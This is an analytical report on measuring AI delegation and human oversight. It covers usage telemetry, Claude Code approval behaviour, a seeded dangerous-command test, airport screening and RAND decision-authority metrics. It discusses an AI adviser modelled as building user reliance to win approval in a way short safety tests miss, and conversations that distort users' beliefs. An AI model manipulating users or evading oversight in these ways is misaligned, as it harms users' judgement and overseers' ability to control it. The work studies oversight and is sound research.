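The best-known conflict between observational studies and experiments is over hormone therapy after menopause. In the Nurses' Health Study, a large American cohort, women taking hormones had about 40% less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them. Many doctors came to believe that hormones protected the heart. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to a combination of oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. The trial ended ahead of schedule in 2002, after about five years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. In the final analysis, women assigned to hormones had 24% more coronary heart disease than women assigned to the placebo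 (95% confidence interval 0% to 54%).

Confounding was an obvious explanation, because women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier than those who did not. A 40% reduction corresponds to an E-value of about 2.7, far below the value for smoking and lung cancer, so a moderately strong hidden factor could have produced the reduction.

The two studies also measured different things. In the trial, the additional heart disease was concentrated in the first year, but the cohort analysis compared current users, many of whom had taken hormones for years, with women who had never used them. Suppose 10,000 women start taking hormones and 10,000 similar women do not. In the first year there are 40 heart attacks among the users and 20 among the others. Because the most vulnerable users have already had heart attacks, the users have only 15 in each of the next four years, while the others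 still have 20. Over five years each group has 100. A study that recruits women after the first year would count 60 heart attacks among the users and 80 among the others, so hormones would appear to reduce heart attacks by a quarter. The E-value could not have detected this error, because it measures only how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the result.

Age at the start of treatment probably mattered too. Women in the trial were 63 on average, and many were more than ten years past menopause, while most of the nurses had started hormones soon after menopause.

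Hernán and colleagues (2008), in *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*, reanalysed the nurses' data by comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. In this comparison, heart disease was 42% higher among the new users in the first two years, though the confidence interval ran from 8% lower to 120% higher. Over the whole follow-up it was 4% lower, close to no effect. They concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the disagreement with the trial. It is less certain whether starting soon after menopause protects the heart, because younger women in both studies had few heart attacks.

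## Usage data as a measure of work delegated to AI

Researchers could measure exposure to cigarettes or hormones by asking people what they smoked or took. For AI, the most detailed evidence of exposure is usage telemetry, the data a provider's systems record about how people use its product. Telemetry can measure delegation, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system, whether or not a person can still check or reverse the result. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude.

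### Summarising conversations without reading them

People tell chatbots private things, such as their illnesses and their employers' plans, and they send far more messages than any staff could read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Claude summarises the conversations instead. Clio first extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of exchanges. A model writes the topic and is instructed to leave out private details.

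Clio then converts each topic into a list of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and sorts the lists into clusters. A model looks at sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and description, again omitting private details. Clio drops any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Analysts see only the remaining clusters, arranged from broad categories such as writing to narrow ones. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

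To test the sorting, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations move between subjects, so Clio probably sorts them less accurately.

In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information. The test was smaller than the 5,000 figure suggests, because there are far fewer clusters than conversations. If the conversations had formed 100 clusters (an assumed figure), a system that leaked private details in 3% of clusters would still have passed about one time in twenty.

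Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Most of its safeguards rely on a model recognising private details, so several could miss the same detail. An accurate summary could also expose something sensitive about a small community without naming anyone. When Anthropic investigates misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Users' privacy therefore depends on the company's internal rules as well as on Clio's design.

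Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts. Clio is not useful for finding rare events, even serious ones, and its data does not cover what people do after they close the chat.

### Automated and augmented conversations

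Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into two main groups. In automated conversations, the user hands over a task with little or no further input. These include directive conversations, in which Claude completes a task with minimal back-and-forth. In augmented conversations, the user learns something, develops a piece of work with Claude or asks for feedback. The figures below come from Anthropic (2026) and cover Claude.ai, its chatbot service. The August shares of automated and augmented conversations are calculated from the changes Anthropic reported.

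| Month | Automated | Augmented | Directive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

Anthropic concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation and that the August figure had overstated its speed. Three readings are weak evidence for a trend, especially when the fall from August to November was as large as the net rise from January to November. Anthropic also suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory of past conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. If so, the figures partly measure changes in the product.

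Each reading also came from only seven days of conversations. Anthropic began sampling continuously for its June 2026 report and found that usage varied strongly with the calendar. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample averages out differences between weekdays and weekends, but not between seasons. Anyone comparing a week in January with one in August could therefore mistake a seasonal change for a trend, as could anyone comparing two isolated readings of carbon dioxide.

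Errors in classification can also look like changes in behaviour. If *p* is the true share of automated conversations, the measured share is:

measured share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Here *s* is the proportion of automated conversations that the classifier labels correctly, and *f* is the proportion of other conversations that it wrongly labels as automated. Suppose *p* is 40%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 10%, so the measured share is 42%. If a new classifier raised *f* to 15%, the measured share would rise to 45% even though nobody had changed how they used Claude. Running both classifiers on the same conversations would reveal the error.

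Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that automation made up 77% of usage among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, much more than on Claude.ai. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a program that sends requests automatically has no one typing replies. An employee may still check the results later, where Anthropic can't see it.

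### Supervising a coding agent

The June 2026 report also rated how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). It compared ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, with Claude Code, which writes and runs software. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 types of output, and averaged 0.37 points higher across all conversations. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated the same tasks more fully in Claude Code. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

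Even among conversations that used the same mid-range model, Sonnet, Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher, so Claude Code users' tendency to choose more capable models doesn't fully explain the gap. Measured autonomy could therefore rise just because people moved from one product to another. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 represents as much autonomy as the step from 4 to 5.

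Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. People who had used the product fewer than 50 times chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

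Anthropic inferred that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of supervision. Experienced users interrupted 9% of turns and new users 5%, but if experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions, they would have interrupted less often per action. Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In 17% of interruptions Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the increase in interruptions as small.

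The experienced users may also have been keener than the others from the start, and so more willing to delegate. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. Comparing each person's early and later sessions would help separate this initial difference from the effect of experience. Delegation may also work better for experienced users. *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job* (Urwin, 2026) reports that a later edition of the Economic Index found them significantly more successful at automating tasks.

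A growing user base can hide an increase in delegation. If existing users approve everything automatically in 40% of sessions and an equal number of newcomers do so in 20%, the average falls from 40% to 30%, although no one has delegated less. Something similar may have affected the longest turns in Claude Code. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat. Anthropic thought one likely reason for the decline was that the number of users had doubled between January and mid-February.

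The same study examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%).

Claude made these judgements, and manual checks showed that it sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as upper limits. But Anthropic also acknowledges that the estimates could be too low, because customers may review an agent's work later in systems Anthropic cannot observe. Even an accurate count of approvals would not show whether people had read what they approved. A 2026 experiment on permission prompts tested this directly.

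### Anthropic's index of its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research it delegates to Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Level 0 means no AI involvement and level 5 means AI works without any human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

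Anthropic rated 26% of the work at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas it measured had reached level 5.

Counting only work above a threshold can make a moderate change look abrupt. Suppose the ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. If the average rose from 2.8 to 3.7, the share of work at level 4 or above would rise from just under 1% to about 27%, and 92% of the work would then be at level 3 or above. Those last two shares are close to Anthropic's August figures, so a rise of less than one level in the average could have produced the whole increase.

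Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. These records may under-represent work that people don't write about. Staff could instead be asked how much AI helps them, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, points out that well-calibrated answers are hard to get from such surveys.

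Outsiders cannot yet check the index. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

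Anthropic also released figures on how it monitors these agents, which are more informative about human oversight. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring blocked about 21,000 of the roughly one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from August, or one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Staff also supervise agents in the course of their work, so those 50 cases are not the only human checks. But at this scale, people depend on software to select which cases to show them.

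### Conversations that could distort a user's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* used Clio to look for more direct signs of a loss of control than how much work people delegate. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

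A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude encouraged false beliefs, or in which a user delegated moral judgements or personal decisions to it. For example, some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's answers word for word.

The researchers sampled 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.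 At the rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for distortion.

The risk was highest in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

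With 1.5 million conversations, chance has little effect on these rates. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, a count that would typically vary by only 3%. Misclassification is a bigger concern. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since two sets of random ratings would agree that closely 62.5% of the time. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

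Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, but keeps those that users rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer. To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 of these rated conversations. The share of these with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, so the releases cannot fully explain it. Conversations about high-risk subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems, or different people may have started giving feedback.

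Better models could also have raised the share by giving users fewer technical failures to complain about. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations have potential for distortion and 50 are complaints about faulty answers. If the complaints fall to 25 and nothing else changes, the same 5 conversations become 6.7% of the remaining 75, which raises the share by a third. The trend in feedback data is therefore weak evidence that the problem grew across all conversations.

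Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Approval was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted on distorted advice or accepted a value judgement that was not their own, probably because many of them regretted it. Approval was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, which suggests that they did not recognise the problem. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of harm. The study could not show that people liked the conversations because of the distortion, since nobody knows how they would have rated different answers.

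### Delegation without lost control

Delegation can also give people more power, which is the main objection to treating it as evidence of lost control. Someone who hands routine paperwork to an AI system may have more time for the decisions they care about. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that neither deference nor the loss of a skill necessarily disempowers people. A sailor with satellite navigation can still choose where to go after forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

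Anthropic's June 2026 report gives this objection some support. It linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to how they used Claude. Those who automated the most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work. They were about as likely as other users to say they were learning more with AI.

The respondents were not typical, though. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and the sample excluded infrequent users. People who already liked AI may also have delegated more. Anthropic acknowledges that people can lose skills even while they report learning more.

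*Who's in Charge?* also cites a randomised trial from 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, whose title summarises the result. The trial is a reason to doubt that people follow advice only when it benefits them, though it does not show that the advice took away anyone's control.

Usage data may not distinguish delegation from lost control, because they record an AI system's decisions but not whether anyone could understand, change or reverse them. Suppose two benefits offices each use an AI system to decide 60% of claims. In the first, caseworkers understand the rules the system applies, can change its instructions and could take over the work tomorrow. The second has dismissed its caseworkers, and nobody there can explain why the system rejects a claim. The provider's data could look identical for both offices.

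People could also lose control with little measurable delegation. A single AI system that sets a ministry's budget priorities would produce far less traffic than thousands of employees using AI to draft emails. *Who's in Charge?* notes that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without much distortion of individual judgement. Everyone might get the help they asked for while employers and governments gradually came to need them less.

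### Other providers and independent surveys

Anthropic's figures cover only people who use Claude. If confident programmers switched to Claude from a rival, Claude's measured autonomy would rise even if programmers as a whole delegated no more than before. *Who's in Charge?* publishes its classification prompts so that other companies can make the same measurements. It also cites two 2025 studies of OpenAI's ChatGPT. It uses one as evidence that people rely on AI for help with decisions at work. The other combined usage data with a randomised trial of ChatGPT's effects on emotional well-being. Neither study gives a figure comparable with Anthropic's shares of automated conversations.

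Some records of AI use are outside any AI provider's control. The public software site GitHub records changes to millions of projects, and Anthropic reports that the share of projects with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Outside researchers could check such a count, but it would miss code that people copied from a chatbot and submitted under their own names.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a sample of firms whether they use AI. It includes firms that use any provider's products and firms that use none, so it can estimate how widely AI has spread through the economy, which one company's usage data cannot. It is also independent of the companies that sell AI. But a yes-or-no question about use cannot measure how much work a firm delegates. A firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot gives the same answer as one that has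 handed most of its decisions to AI agents.

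## Testing whether human approval still works as a check

In usage data, someone who approves every request without reading it still counts as a human check.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who rejects every dangerous request and nothing else approves 99.9% of requests, and a reviewer who approves every request without reading it approves 100%. The approval rate therefore differs by only 0.1 percentage point between perfect review and no review.

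In practice the difference is even harder to see, because people also reject harmless requests, for instance when they would rather do the job another way:

approval rate = 1 − *d* × *h* − (1 − *d*) × *f*

Here *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *h* is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer rejects, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer rejects. If *d* is 0.1% and *f* is 3%, the approval rate is 96.9% when *h* is 100% and 97.0% when *h* is zero. A fall in *f* from 3% to 2.9% would raise the approval rate by about as much as a complete loss of vigilance.

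A seeded test measures *h* directly. Someone places a known error or danger in a reviewer's normal work and records whether the reviewer catches it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, proposes such tests to find out whether the people overseeing AI are rubber-stamping its decisions.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a large test of this kind. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one of Claude Code's permission prompts changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

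Only 143 testers rejected the command, or 13.6%. Chance makes that figure uncertain by about 2 points either way:

2 × √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053) ≈ 0.021

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a similar decline in other monotonous work: in one study, airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. But Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it did not, the testers who answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

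In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure covers only the prompts people still see, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, so they don't accept everything automatically. But they may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would catch. Anthropic could test that by planting flaws in plans.

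The experiment may have understated people's vigilance, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. It may also have overstated their vigilance, because they knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that approval can become a weak check, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often working programmers miss real dangers.

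Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, because it used the experiment to justify making automated approval the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August. The programmer Simon Willison reports that an Anthropic employee told him before the results appeared that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer".

### Test images in airport baggage

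Airports have long used seeded tests. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many tests it takes to judge one person. Some images are much harder than others, so a screener's score after a few tests depends largely on luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum,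 provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

Specialists recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its reliability becomes:

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 tests and 0.9 takes about 390. Anthropic's single test per person could estimate the average for a group but gave almost no information about any individual. Collecting even 100 tests would take a long time if they were rare. With test images in 2.9% of bags, the rate at this airport, a screener would see 100 after about 3,400 bags. If only one permission prompt in 1,000 were a test, a user would see 100 after about 100,000 prompts.

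A high score might show only that someone is good at spotting artificial images. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the test images looked unrealistic. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' scores on the test images predicted how well they did in the covert tests. Anthropic did not check whether testers who caught the planted command were also better at catching real ones.

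### Why people miss rare dangers

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Training does not prevent this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and US airport screeners make the same kind of error.

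*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also become less willing to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms.

That reluctance is partly reasonable. Suppose a reviewer objects to 90% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, more than nine in ten objections will be mistaken. A reviewer who learns from experience will object less often and so miss more of the real dangers. The figures from these experiments do not carry over directly, because reading a command differs from searching an X-ray, but people reviewing commands have the same reason to object less.

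Test images make threats appear more often, so they can change the vigilance they are meant to measure. While the tests continue, screeners may also find more real threats, because they can't tell in advance which threats are tests. But a score from a period of frequent testing could overstate how vigilant people would be after the tests stopped.

Using planted targets to improve detection is harder. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare ones, but these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not detect more cancers than having two people screen each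 case.

### Keeping the skill to take over

A reviewer who notices a problem may still need the skill to do the work without AI. The best-known evidence on whether people keep that skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

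Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen, and whether it was on depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

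Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after its removal. The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

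| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Poland, doctors' detection rate was lower after AI was introduced than before, even when they were using it. This is odd because randomised trials have typically found that such tools raise the rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit because using AI had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse at working without it. Kehoe's villagers were a misleading comparison group for the same reason, since they had already been exposed to lead.

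The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the decline, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

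Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. If busier doctors hurried, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, though the study was too small to rule out a large change.

The dispute continued in published letters. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may reasonably give more attention to other parts of the examination. They called this "skill reallocation" and thought it became unsafe only if hospitals let unaided skills disappear. They recommended measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate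 hypotheses, not to settle the question.

The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study, because the two measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Several of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so a small loss of skill is hard to rule out.

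*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the wider medical evidence and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting any such harm is. A trial that randomly gave some doctors AI for several months, then tested everyone without it, would provide a clearer answer.

### Replacing the reviewer with a better check

If people catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, a more accurate automated check could make the work safer. In Anthropic's experiment, automated approval blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. Using both checks would have blocked 943, only 6 more than automated approval alone.

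Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

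Sánchez describes an independent example from medicine, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two people. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists still took part, so the trial supports giving some of the work to AI rather than removing people altogether.

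An automated check could even make human reviewers more vigilant. If it sent them only suspicious requests, dangerous ones would no longer be so rare that reviewers stopped expecting them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous, and the check flags 89 of those and 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then see about 1,090 requests, and the share that were dangerous would rise from 0.1% to 8%.

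But the share of dangerous commands blocked measures safety, not who is in control. People formally keep control over the automated check, because users can switch back to manual approval and a company's administrators can turn the check off. The experiment did not test whether people would notice if the check began to allow different things, whether they understood the agent's work well enough to redirect it, or whether they could finish the work themselves. Testing the last of these would require a drill in which they work without AI.

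Even a reviewer who spots a danger may not be able to stop it. A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that organisations may respond slowly to a correctly identified problem, or avoid acting for fear of legal liability. A test that ends when the reviewer clicks "reject" would miss both failures, so the tester would have to continue until someone with the authority to stop the system had done so.

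## What an independent record of human control would need

A reviewer who spots a dangerous decision can stop it only if they have enough authority, alone or together with others. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, proposes measuring how people and AI systems share that authority. Moon and Boudreaux found no widely accepted metrics for tracking how far people are losing the power to make collective decisions.

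### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux take their metrics from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle an outcome if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The metrics track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many of their members are human.

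In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members who agree can decide the outcome, so the minimal coalitions are the ten possible groups of three. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace human members.

| AI members | Human-only trios | Mixed trios | AI-only trios |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, people still hold most of the seats, but only one trio can decide without an AI system's vote. With three, no human-only trio remains, and the AI members can decide by themselves. The first replacement removes six of the ten human-only trios, more than any later one. A count of human seats would not show this difference, because it falls by one with each replacement.

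The minimal coalitions have three members in every row, so measuring only their size would reveal no change. Size matters when people leave and nobody replaces them. If the committee shrank to three people, any two could decide, even though no AI system had gained a vote. Moon and Boudreaux call the loss of human decision-makers disenfranchisement and treat it separately from giving AI systems decision-making power. The formal end state in their model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so analysts need to know who belongs to the coalition as well as how large it is.

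### Influence without a vote

Moon and Boudreaux also describe agenda control, in which an AI system determines which options people see. Suppose an AI shortlists 5 of 200 job applicants and a committee of five people chooses among them. All ten possible three-person majorities on the committee are human, but the AI has already rejected 195 applicants. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible, because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. An outside tester could reveal some of this control by adding a few randomly chosen rejected applicants to the shortlist and recording how often the committee prefers them.

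An AI system can gain influence just by giving advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only send messages. Its influence is the share of a person's choices that follow the advice instead of what the person would have done anyway, and it changes with use:

new influence = (1 − *d*) × *e* + *c* × (1 − *e*)

Here *e* is the current influence, *c* is how strongly a message builds reliance, and *d* is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose each round lasts a week, *e* starts at 10%, *c* is 5% and *d* is 1%. Influence reaches 48% after twelve weeks and 80% after a year. If each of the five members of a human committee independently relied on the adviser to that extent, at least three would follow it in 94% of votes. Applying RAND's metrics to the committee's formal membership would still give a count of ten human trios.

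Oberman shows that certifying a limit on influence once, at deployment, gives no useful guarantee against this growth. Checking messages one at a time can also fail, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. In one worked example, an adviser rewarded for approval does best by simply answering in fifteen-round sessions, but by building reliance in sixteen-round sessions. A safety test that uses short conversations could therefore miss behaviour that earns more approval only in longer ones.

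This is a mathematical argument, with no data from real users, and Oberman calls the equation for reliance a caricature. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own. Influence therefore has to be measured in practice. Boudreaux sets out his ideas before asking an AI model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him. An employer could ask staff to do the same for a random sample of decisions, then record how often they change their answers after consulting the AI and whether the new answers are better.

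### A record for benefit decisions

Boudreaux suggests tracking changes in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. A usable record also has to specify how to measure these things in a particular place. For example, in an office that decides disability benefit claims, an AI system might recommend granting or refusing each claim, and a caseworker would accept or overturn the recommendation. The table sets out one possible design for a record in such an office.

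| What to record | Instrument | Baseline | Frequency | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Sampled decision logs, checked against staff permissions and time spent on each claim | Rules and staffing before AI | Monthly | A signature may pass for a decision |
| Influence of advice | Caseworkers' own answers, written before they see the AI's | The same caseworkers' answers in the first months | Monthly | People may take more care when they must answer first |
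| Correct overturning | An outside panel that re-decides sampled claims without seeing earlier answers | The panel's review of claims from before AI | Monthly | The panel may share the caseworkers' blind spots |
| Seeded tests | Invented claims with wrong AI recommendations | Results when the system was new | Continuous, with quarterly results | Staff may recognise invented claims |
| Time to restore human operation | A drill with the AI switched off | Speed and accuracy before AI | Twice a year | Managers may bring in extra staff |
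| Outcomes for claimants | Appeals, payment records and a survey of claimants | Several years before AI, and offices that adopt it later | Quarterly | Benefit rules or the economy may change |

The office could easily misread a fall in the overturn rate, because it could mean that the AI is making fewer mistakes or that caseworkers are catching fewer of them. Suppose the office decides 10,000 claims a month. At first the AI gets 1,000 wrong, and caseworkers overturn 900 of its recommendations, 800 of them correctly. Two years later they overturn only 180, or 1.8% of all claims, and 160 of those correctly. They still catch 80% of the AI's mistakes if it now makes 200, but only 16% if it still makes 1,000.

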